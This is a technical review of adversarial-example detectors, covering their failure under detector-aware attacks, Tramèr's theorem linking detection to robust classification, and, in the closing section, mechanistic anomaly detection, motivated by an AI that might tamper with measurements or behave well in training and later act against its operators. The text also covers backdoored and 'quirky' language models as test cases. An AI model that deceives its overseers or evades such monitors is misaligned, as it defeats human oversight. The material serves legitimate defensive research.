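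Metzen and colleagues' detector, a small network attached to one of the classifier's inner layers, caught 81% of CW images but also flagged 28% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about three in 1,000 flags would be correct. Carlini and Wagner seem to have trained the detector on CW images, since they say they trained it the same way as another detector, which they had trained on CW images. If so, poor transfer from one attack to another cannot fully explain the drop from 99%.

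The small size of the changes is a more likely reason. CW changed CIFAR-10 images by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.169, which is less than the 0.22 produced by moving every pixel value one step out of 255. The detector might also have done somewhat better in a different position. Carlini and Wagner attached it after the first block of layers, but a later layer had worked better for detecting DeepFool, another attack that seeks the smallest change.

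Xin Li and Fuxin Li built another detector using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which data varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on, and describes each data point by its position along these directions. They applied PCA to the activations of each convolutional layer and used a separate simple classifier for each layer. The detector accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it.

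This design works well only if each stage raises almost no false alarms, as the first stage did in the original test on ImageNet with an older attack. If each of five stages wrongly flags 37% of clean images, and they err independently, together they flag $1 - 0.63^5$, or about 90%. Carlini and Wagner measured false alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 for the whole detector, which make it useless on these two datasets. They changed the dataset as well as the attack, so the difference from the original result can't be attributed to CW alone.

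### Why kernel density failed on CIFAR-10

Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that measures how crowded the training data is around an input's activations. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $t$ the class that the network assigns to $x$, and $X_t$ the training images of that class. The kernel density score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|a(x) - a(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

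where $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With $\sigma = 1$ and three training images at squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the score is about 0.37. At squared distances of 4, 5 and 6, it is about 0.009. The detector flags an input when its score is too low.

The method detected CW images on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each adversarial image with its original and found that the adversarial image had the higher score, meaning the detector rated it as more normal, 80% of the time.

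If the detector uses the same threshold for every image, it can flag an altered copy and pass the original only when the copy has the lower score, which happened in at most 20% of pairs. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by at most 20 percentage points at any threshold. An operator who accepts 5% false alarms would catch at most 25% of these attacks.

A likely cause is that the score compares an image with the class the network chose, which is the wrong class when an attack succeeds. The attack can move the activations of a cat image into a crowded region of the dog class, while many unaltered cat images lie in sparse regions of their own class. Actual attacks can therefore make a cat image look like an ordinary dog image to the detector, at least by this measure.

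A different detector might still have caught the attacked images. The LID detector, for example, caught most low-confidence CW images on CIFAR-10, though on a different network. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method, which succeeded on MNIST, is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's features. Researchers had already found that a very similar method resists attacks on MNIST.

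### The dropout detector

Feinman and colleagues' other detector held up much better. It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a random selection of units each time, a technique called dropout. If $F_r(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities in run $r$ and there are $L$ runs, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

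$U$ is the variance of each class probability over the runs, summed over the classes. With two classes, $U$ is 0.005 if half the runs give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other half give 0.85 and 0.15. It is 0.32 if half the runs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs, and on MNIST they flagged images with $U$ above 0.02.

Against the CW attack that was not designed to evade it, the detector caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It was the only detector with clear figures that did better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. The 95% figure has no reported false alarm rate, so it is hard to say how useful the detector would have been in practice.

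The result may also depend on where CW stops. Dropping out some units is likely to change the class of an image just past a class boundary, but may not change the class of one deep inside the wrong class. CW is a strong attack in that it finds very small changes, but these are not the hardest case for every detector. A similar dropout detector in the LID study did far worse than chance on an iterative attack that continued after the label flipped.

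### The border pixels of MNIST

One of the ten detectors, from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, applied PCA directly to the pixels. It was based on the premise that adversarial images differ from natural ones mainly in the late components, the directions in which natural images hardly vary. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on MNIST, the first components looked the same for both kinds of image, the late ones differed greatly, and the detector caught attacks made without knowledge of it.

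They then looked for the cause. Each MNIST image shows a digit centred on a 28 by 28 grid, so most pixels at the edge are zero in nearly every image. PCA lists the directions with the least variation last, and for MNIST these consist almost entirely of border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images.

A corner pixel may be zero in every training image of a digit. If an attack raises it to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, nobody will see the difference, but the change is enormous relative to that pixel's usual spread, which is practically zero. A much larger change to the digit's strokes could easily stay within the normal range, because strokes vary a lot from one image to the next.

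The correlation between late components and attacks was real, but it came from how people had prepared the MNIST dataset, which gave the images an empty border. The correlation would have appeared again on new MNIST digits and with any attack that changed the border, and a larger test set would only have made it look more certain. An attack that did not change the border would not have produced it, even on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

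Detectors that read activations instead of pixels still have this problem. A unit that receives input only from the corner of an MNIST image has the same activation for almost every digit. A box monitor would record a near-zero range for that unit, and a Mahalanobis detector would divide by a tiny variance. Both would then react strongly to any change in the corner, including random noise. A noise control and a second dataset are therefore worth the extra work, even when the first results look perfect.

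### When the attacker knows the detector

All ten detectors failed once Carlini and Wagner took them into account, but some required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average $L_2$ change was 2.05 with no detector. It rose to 2.26 and 2.31 for the two networks trained on attacked images, 3.68 for dropout and 3.81 for kernel density. People begin to notice the changes at the last two sizes. On CIFAR-10, the change grew by 34% for Metzen and colleagues' detector and about fivefold for dropout, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

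Ranking these detectors by how many unaware CW images they caught would put them in the wrong order for an informed attacker. On MNIST, the two networks trained on attacked images caught at least 98% of unaware CW images, but increased the distortion an informed attacker needed by only 10% to 13%. The dropout detector caught 75% and increased the required distortion by 80%.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial examples from natural images. Their experiments support this for the properties that the ten detectors used, on two sets of small images, but cannot rule out that such a property exists.

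### Detectors that their own developers attacked in 2026

Detector-aware tests are now more common, but the detector's own developers often run them. Such a test is informative only if the attack is strong.

In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their GraphRectify detector after transferring it to a new classifier, using four detector-aware attacks on three datasets. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%. The transferred detector's average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier.

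Accuracy at the preset threshold was only 71%. If half the test images were attacked, and the scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.877 would mean about 79% accuracy at the best threshold. The preset threshold was therefore probably wrong for these attacks, and an operator cannot change it after seeing them.

Detection improved as the attacks took more steps, with an AUROC of 0.836 for one step, 0.874 for 20 and 0.912 for 100. This is also odd, because an attacker trying to evade the detector should do at least as well with 100 steps as with one. The longer attacks may have been optimized mostly to fool the classifier, in which case 0.877 overstates how well GraphRectify would do against a more determined attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that they tested only $L_\infty$ changes and a fixed set of attacks, and they call for stronger ones.

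A month later, the same two researchers published a stricter test in *Learning to Verify*. They aimed a separate attack at each detector and counted only images that the classifier put in the attacker's chosen class. The new detector in this test is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks aimed at both networks. It flags an image when it gives a low probability to the class that the classifier chose. The results for PGD, with SVHN a set of house-number photographs, were:

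| AUROC when the attack targets this detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At least about 97% of the successful attacks got past each of the older detectors. The verifier did far better, but 51% to 57% of attacks still got past it at a false alarm rate of about 5%, and 71% to 78% did at a rate of 1%.

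These figures cast doubt on better results reported for the same kinds of detector. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's October paper on vision-language models, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.74 under detector-aware PGD on CIFAR-10, and kernel density and LID averaged 0.69 and 0.66 over three detector-aware attacks. The Mahalanobis AUROC in the November test was less than 0.01. The two papers used different networks and different versions of the Mahalanobis distance, so the comparison is not controlled. But the October table gives no attack success rates, and the size of the gap suggests that the October attacks were weaker.

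*Learning to Verify* uses signature-guided training, which first selects up to 256 activations per class that best separate genuine members of the class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. These "signatures" help generate harder training attacks, but the finished detector does not use them. Removing the signatures raised the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83. In a separate comparison, removing the training on detector-aware attacks lowered it from 0.82 to 0.01. The signatures helped the detector classify clean images, but its resistance to attack came from the detector-aware training.

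Through that training, the verifier learns to recover the correct label of an attacked image, which makes it close to a robust classifier. This is consistent with a proof, covered in the next section, that links detecting attacked images to classifying them correctly.

The verifier also did not protect against every kind of change. With CW attacks limited to 3.0 in $L_2$, about 95% got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 38% on STL-10. The verifier had trained on $L_\infty$ changes of at most 8/255, which cannot exceed 1.74 in $L_2$ on a 32 by 32 colour image, so the CW attacks could make larger changes than any in training. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96, and at that size the training changes could reach 5.2. If the experiment kept the images at full size, as the longer processing time suggests, the size of the changes could explain much of the difference between the datasets.

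Testing many inputs together may make evasion harder. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of a batch of inputs with those of trusted images. The method reshuffles the two groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone produces, then flags the batch if the real difference is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones. One measure, which compares how widely the activations spread, flagged every batch of ten attacked images when the attack did not target it and 19% when the attack did. Combined with a measure based on sensitivity to random noise, it flagged 82% of batches under an informed attack, and practically all of them once the batch size reached 20.

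Every image in those batches was adversarial. When only 10 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, the combined test flagged 35% of batches, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a burst of attacks than a single altered image in ordinary traffic. Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the data can cause false alarms.

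### Attackers who may not know the detector

People often reply that real attackers may not know which detector they face, or that there is one at all. This must be true of some attackers, and modern detectors can be very good against them. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) combine activations from several layers of a CLIP model. Their detector caught between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks in five tests where the attacks did not take the detector into account, and it flagged only 27 of 100,000 clean images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, nearly four in five of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than most of the detectors discussed so far would achieve.

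Wan and Yang limit their claim to attacks that target only the classifier, but detection rates can vary widely even among those. The strongest competing detector in their test flagged over 95% of images from four of the attacks but only 59% from the fifth, another version of PGD.

The reply is weaker against an attacker who can guess the type of detector. Carlini and Wagner tested this case in 2017 with their limited-knowledge attacker, who has to work without the trained detector. The results on MNIST were:

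- For one of the networks trained on attacked images, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as with no detector, and needed changes only 4% larger.
- For Metzen and colleagues' detector, it succeeded 84% of the time, or 98% with changes 28% larger.
- For dropout, it succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger.
- For kernel density, an attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, needed no larger changes than one with full knowledge.

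Hiding the trained detector therefore gave little protection. The attacker in these tests knew the type of detector and, where the detector was separate from the classifier, had full access to the classifier. Someone attacking a closed commercial system may have neither, so we can't conclude from these figures that such an attack would be equally easy. But an operator who uses a published method can't safely assume that attackers don't know about it.

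Keeping part of the method secret may help more. The detector of Kaul and colleagues, which did well on most standard alterations, depends on a secret key. Its detection rate was 65% against an informed attacker who knew three quarters of the key, and 55%, which they describe as near chance, against one who knew the whole key. The decline was gradual, so an attacker could gain a large advantage with only part of the key.

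## What theory says about detecting every attack

A benchmark measures a detector's average error on the images that one attack produces, but a claim of robustness is about the worst alteration that the rules allow. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on standard attacks and still fail the re-tests described above.

### One attack and all permitted attacks

Treat the classifier and its detector as a single system $f$ that answers each input either with a class or with $\bot$, meaning "flagged". Take a test image $x$ with correct class $y$ and an altered copy $\hat x$. Let $e(x, \hat x)$ be 1 if the system flags or misclassifies the original, or if it accepts the copy and gives it a wrong class. Otherwise $e$ is 0. An attack $A$ chooses one copy, $A(x)$, at a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The average error on that attack and the worst-case error are

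$$E_A = \mathbb{E}\big[e(x, A(x))\big], \qquad E_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon} e(x,\hat x)\Big].$$

The copy $A(x)$ is one of the candidates in the maximum, so the maximum for each image is at least $e(x, A(x))$. Averaging over images preserves this inequality, so $E_{\text{worst}} \ge E_A$ for every attack that stays within the limit.

A benchmark can therefore refute a claim of robustness but cannot prove one. Suppose a developer claims an error of at most 10% against any attack within 8/255. If one attack produces an error of 30% on a large test set, the claim is false. If the attack produces an error of 2%, the worst-case error could still be anything from 2% to 100%. The paper *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, accordingly treats the defence's accuracy under ordinary PGD as an upper bound on its robustness.

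The gap can be large in practice. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test a CIFAR-10 classifier with a published accuracy of 66.9% under attack, and they measured only 26.9%. Even that figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might reduce it further.

Testing several attacks is less informative than it seems if a paper reports each one separately. Suppose five attacks each cause errors on 5% of images. If they all succeed on the same images, the worst-case error is at least 5%, but if no two succeed on the same image, it is at least 25%. A table with one detection rate per attack does not show how much the attacks overlap.

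### A perfect score without protection

A toy network shows how much the two errors can differ. Its inputs are pairs of numbers, and its two hidden units copy them. The network outputs "plus" if the sum of the two is positive and "minus" if it is negative. All ordinary inputs are either $(0.5, 0)$, which belongs to plus, or $(-0.5, 0)$, which belongs to minus. The detector flags any input that makes the second hidden unit nonzero. An attacker may change each number by up to 0.6.

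FGSM moves both numbers by the full 0.6, turning $(0.5, 0)$ into $(-0.1, -0.6)$. The network then wrongly classifies the input as "minus", and the detector flags it because the second unit is at −0.6. The same happens in reverse for the other class. The detector flags every FGSM input and no ordinary one, so phi is exactly 1, however many inputs the test includes.

An attacker could instead change only the first number, turning $(0.5, 0)$ into $(-0.1, 0)$. The network would again give the wrong answer, but the second unit would stay at zero, so the detector would not flag the input. The detector's average error is 0% on FGSM and 100% on this attack, which stays within the same perturbation limit.

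A stricter detector that accepts only the two ordinary inputs would catch both attacks. But if the limit were 1, an attacker could turn $(0.5, 0)$ into $(-0.5, 0)$, an ordinary member of the other class. No detector could flag that input without also flagging ordinary ones. The distance between the classes therefore limits both how much a detector can achieve and how robust a classifier can be.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

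Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, made this connection precise. His theorem covers any detector, whether it reads pixels, activations or outputs. It compares two quantities:

- The *robust risk with detection* at distance $\epsilon$ is $E_{\text{worst}}$ as defined above. The system must classify the original correctly, and must either flag or correctly classify every copy within $\epsilon$.
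- The *robust risk* of a classifier that cannot flag anything is the share of images for which at least one copy within the limit, including the original itself, gets a wrong class.

The theorem says that if a detector has robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, one can build from it a classifier with robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

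1. Run the detector system on $\hat x$. If it accepts the input, give the class that it gives.
2. If it flags the input, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and give that input's class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an image $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ with $d(x, \hat x) \le \epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the class must be correct, since $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector flags $\hat x$, the search is certain to find something, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

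$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and since the detector accepts $x'$, its class must be correct too. The classifier is therefore right at distance $\epsilon/2$ on every image for which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$. It also does at least as well as the detector on clean images, because it gives the same answer on every clean image the detector accepts.

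The strict toy detector, for example, is fully robust at a limit of 0.9, because no attacker can get from one ordinary input to the other. The theorem therefore gives a classifier that withstands changes of up to 0.45. An attacker within that limit can turn $(0.5, 0)$ into $(0.05, -0.45)$, which the original network misclassifies. The detector flags the changed input, so the new classifier searches within 0.45 of it. The search finds $(0.5, 0)$ but not the other ordinary input, which is 0.55 away, so the classifier answers "plus".

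Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose someone sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise flips some of the digits. The receiver can detect up to two flips, because it takes three to turn one message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer message. If two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver will wrongly choose 111. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, the attack to the noise, and the classifier's search to the correction step.

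The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector that flags any input with a differently classified input within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the detector accepts a copy $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier gets wrong. Then the classifier gives the same wrong class to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$. That point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, which contradicts the classifier's robustness on $x$. However, the detector may flag every clean image on which the classifier is not robust.

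### What a claim of 90% implies

Tramèr's main example is a CIFAR-10 detector claimed to have 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, where flagging an attack counts as a success for the detector. By the theorem, if the claim is true, there is a classifier that never flags anything and has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier of that kind, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Readers in 2022 would have doubted a paper that claimed 90% for a classifier, but might well have accepted the equivalent claim about a detector.

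The comparison figure has since risen. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its accuracy at 4/255 should fall between those two figures, whose midpoint is about 84%.

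The true value is probably slightly higher. Tramèr gives the older classifier's accuracy as 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255, so it falls slowly at first and then faster. If the newer classifier follows a similar curve, its accuracy should be roughly 85% at 4/255. A detector with 90% at 8/255 would still imply a record, but the margin would be about 5 points instead of 11.

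There may also be a limit to how accurate a detector can be. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their classifier, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. They estimate that people would classify only about 90% of all the attacked test images correctly. This estimate is rough because the study had only three participants, all from the research team. Still, readers should be suspicious of a detector with a claimed robust accuracy well above 90% at 16/255, because it would imply a classifier that does better than people at 8/255.

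### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust risk with detection, so he bounded it by adding three error rates:

$$\text{robust risk} \le \text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean images}.$$

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of up to 19% and a clean error of 5% for $L_2$ changes of up to 4.0. These rates add up to 44%, which implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that distance.

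For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best known one. Several of these detectors have appeared earlier:

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Implied classifier accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| *NIC* | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
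| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which slightly overstates the results. The gap is only 7 points for Feinman and colleagues' detector, and another ImageNet detector has an implied accuracy of 7%, against 5% for the state of the art. But adding the three error rates can count the same image more than once, so the implied accuracies may be too low. Tramèr also chose the detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, and papers that report only an AUROC give no useful bound, so 12 in 14 is not an estimate for the whole field.

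None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. The figures are implausible mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr reads those results as estimates of the worst case. The theorem does not cast doubt on the measurements, because a detector can catch 99% of ordinary PGD images without implying anything about classifiers. The implausible conclusion follows only if someone takes that 99% as the detection rate for every attack within the limit.

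Some of the papers did test detector-aware attacks, but the check suggests that those attacks were too weak. Raghuram and colleagues allowed $L_2$ changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With a limit that large, an attacker can often replace one ordinary image with another, as in the toy example with a limit of 1. Yet the reported miss rate was at most 5%, at a false alarm rate of 20%.

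### Using the check

To apply the check to a new paper, a reader can add up the three error rates at a fixed threshold, subtract the sum from 100%, and compare the result with the accuracy of the best robust classifier for the same dataset and norm at half the size limit. If the implied classifier would be a large improvement, either the paper contains an unannounced breakthrough or the attacks were too weak. Weak attacks are usually the more likely explanation, particularly for a detector that applies a simple statistical test to a network's activations.

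Passing the check shows much less. For example, Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 99% of PGD images and 89% of AutoAttack images at 8/255, with 5% false alarms. Assuming a clean error of 5%, these results would imply classifiers with 89% and 79% accuracy, respectively, at 4/255. The first accuracy is above the estimated record and the second is below it, but neither is based on an attack designed to evade the detector.

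A detector can also be useful and still pass the check. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined a robust classifier with a rule that rejects inputs too close to a class boundary, much like the detector in the converse theorem. Their system also trains on the unlabelled test inputs before answering. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, above the 66.6% they cite as the best for a classifier that cannot reject inputs. They note that this is below the 79% ceiling implied by Tramèr's comparison.

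They also compared attacks on a simpler robust classifier with the same kind of rejection rule. The standard attack, AutoAttack, left its accuracy at 59.2%, while an attack designed to account for the rejection rule lowered it to 45.8%. The standard attack therefore gave a substantially inflated estimate of robustness, even for a detector built on a robust classifier.

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because they come with a proof for each image that no alteration within the limit can succeed. Tramèr found that the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, while a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This is good evidence that the factor of two roughly describes what current methods can do, at least for certified defences.

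### Where the theorem stops

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is impractical because, for each flagged input, it has to search every image within $\epsilon/2$ for one that a neural network accepts, and no known method can do this reliably in a reasonable time. A robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier did. The plausibility check also assumes that a slow classifier would be nearly as hard to build as a fast one.

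Tramèr defends this assumption by arguing that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new images. The theorem's classifier needs no extra training data because it uses the finished detector as it is. The argument is reasonable but not a proof. Bartoldson and colleagues improved robustness partly by using more computation, although they used it during training, while the theorem's classifier uses it for each prediction.

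The proof also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which replace one connected region of an image, do not easily meet this requirement. Two small patches in opposite corners make a combined change that no single small patch could produce, so patch size does not obey the inequality.

Another limitation is that Tramèr's definition never penalises a detector for flagging an altered image, even if the alteration is small or harmless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore proposes a penalty for flagging that depends on the size of the alteration.

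### Models with many correct answers

The theorem is about classification, where each input has one correct answer. A language model can answer the same request correctly in many ways, and there is usually no agreed limit on how much an attacker can change the request. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study this case without such a limit in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*.

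In their set-up, a defender trains a model and gives it to an attacker, who sends back inputs chosen to make it fail. *Defence by detection* means the defender must flag the inputs whenever the model's answers are wrong. *Defence by mitigation* means the defender may replace the model's answers with better ones, and must either answer correctly or flag the inputs. In both cases, the defender may only rarely flag ordinary inputs.

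Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, a defence that detects attacks exists exactly when a defence that mitigates them does. A defender who can detect attacks can mitigate them in this sense by returning the model's own answers along with any flag. A defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by comparing the replacement answers with the model's and flagging a large disagreement. These conversions are fast, unlike Tramèr's construction. The result is weaker than Tramèr's in one respect, because a defender who mitigates may still flag inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer.

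The comparison fails when a request has many correct answers, since two good models will often answer it differently. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, given some standard cryptographic tools. Each input in this task has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level $k$ is itself an input at level $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ or higher. A model trained on $K$ examples can answer inputs up to about level $K$. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers until it reaches an input that the model cannot answer.

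Half of the ordinary inputs in this task are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts the hard input too. The detector cannot distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input, even with far more data than the model trained on. But a defender who collects only about $\sqrt{K}$ new examples can build a slightly stronger model that answers the hard input correctly. The attacker cannot reach much harder inputs because the original model's answers do not go far beyond its own level.

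This result shows that Tramèr's link between detection and correct answers need not carry over to generative models. A working detector still gives a defence by mitigation in Gluch and Goldwasser's sense, but a system that answers hostile inputs safely may be unable to detect them. The task is artificial, and the result does not show that real jailbreaks are undetectable.

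## Whether success on attacks predicts success on other failures

Many failures of deployed networks involve no attacker. A camera may film a kind of object that was missing from the training images, a classifier may misread an ordinary photograph, or a model may reach an acceptable answer for reasons its operators would reject. Whether a detector that catches attacks also catches these failures depends on what it responds to. A detector that has learned the traces of PGD won't find them in an image that no algorithm has altered. One that responds to unfamiliar activations may flag new objects, but could easily miss a typical-looking photograph that the network misclassifies.

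### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model reaches its answer through an unusual internal mechanism. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* divides the task into three parts: a network, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The developer may have the untrusted inputs during training but doesn't know which are anomalous. There is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so benchmarks rely on intuitive judgements.

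Researchers study these detectors because they worry that an AI might tamper with measurements so that a bad situation looks good, or that it might behave well in training for strategic reasons and then act against its operators once it could succeed. They cannot wait for a real case to test the detectors, so they need a stand-in.

A backdoor is one possible stand-in for misbehaviour by a strategic AI. But someone has to train the network to respond to the hidden trigger, which may make backdoors too easy to counter. For example, further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes little sense against a strategic AI, whose trusted data is just its normal training data. The main worry is an AI that misbehaves at the first opportunity without ever having practised. Adversarial examples resemble this more closely because nobody trained the classifier to call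 an altered cat a dog, so Erik suggests that they might be a better stand-in in this respect.

Success on attacks may not predict success on other failures. Erik notes that research on adversarial examples assumes different threats, and that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases. The results of Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector may have learned patterns specific to an attack algorithm, which an AI acting on its own would not show. Most image attacks also produce a visibly wrong answer, whereas successful tampering produces one that looks right.

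A commenter on the post proposed a test that avoids this last difference. An attacker would search for a string that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. The detector would have to distinguish cases where the string caused that answer from cases where the model did the sum. A reply pointed out that if 170 is also the correct answer to the attacked question, it is hard to know how much the string contributed. If 170 is wrong, the mechanism is more clearly unusual, but may be much easier to detect.

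### Language models that answer in two ways

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested such detectors without attacks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob. The detector's task was to distinguish these two behaviors using the model's internals.

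In an earlier version of these datasets, a detector could succeed just by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted data had easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test had hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name or a harder question no longer indicated Bob. With the extra names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did no better than before on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse.

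The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten tasks, both as an average over detectors and for the best detector:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
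| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Across all ten tasks, the averages range from 0.415 to 0.971. On Llama, the average was at least 0.89 for every arithmetic task and at most 0.53 for every other task. No detector worked for all tasks and models. The best scores are also higher than an operator should expect, because the operator would have to choose a detector before seeing the results.

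Detection averaged only about 0.5 on the population and sentiment questions, even though Llama did learn to switch between characters on them. The low scores on the hemisphere and science questions are easier to explain, because Llama did not properly learn to separate the two characters there, which left little to detect. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with "true" the correct answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones. In a project update, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

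Detection depended strongly on how far apart the two characters were in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation vector for one character and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over both. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't use this to predict whether a detector will work, because computing $S$ requires labelled examples of the anomaly.

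It is also unclear what the successful detectors were picking up. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ, so it was not simply detecting wrong answers. It may have detected that the model reached the same answer by a different route, which is the aim of the method, or only which character was in the prompt. Modular addition on Mistral is some evidence for the second explanation, because the average AUROC was 0.88 even though the model barely changed its behaviour between characters.

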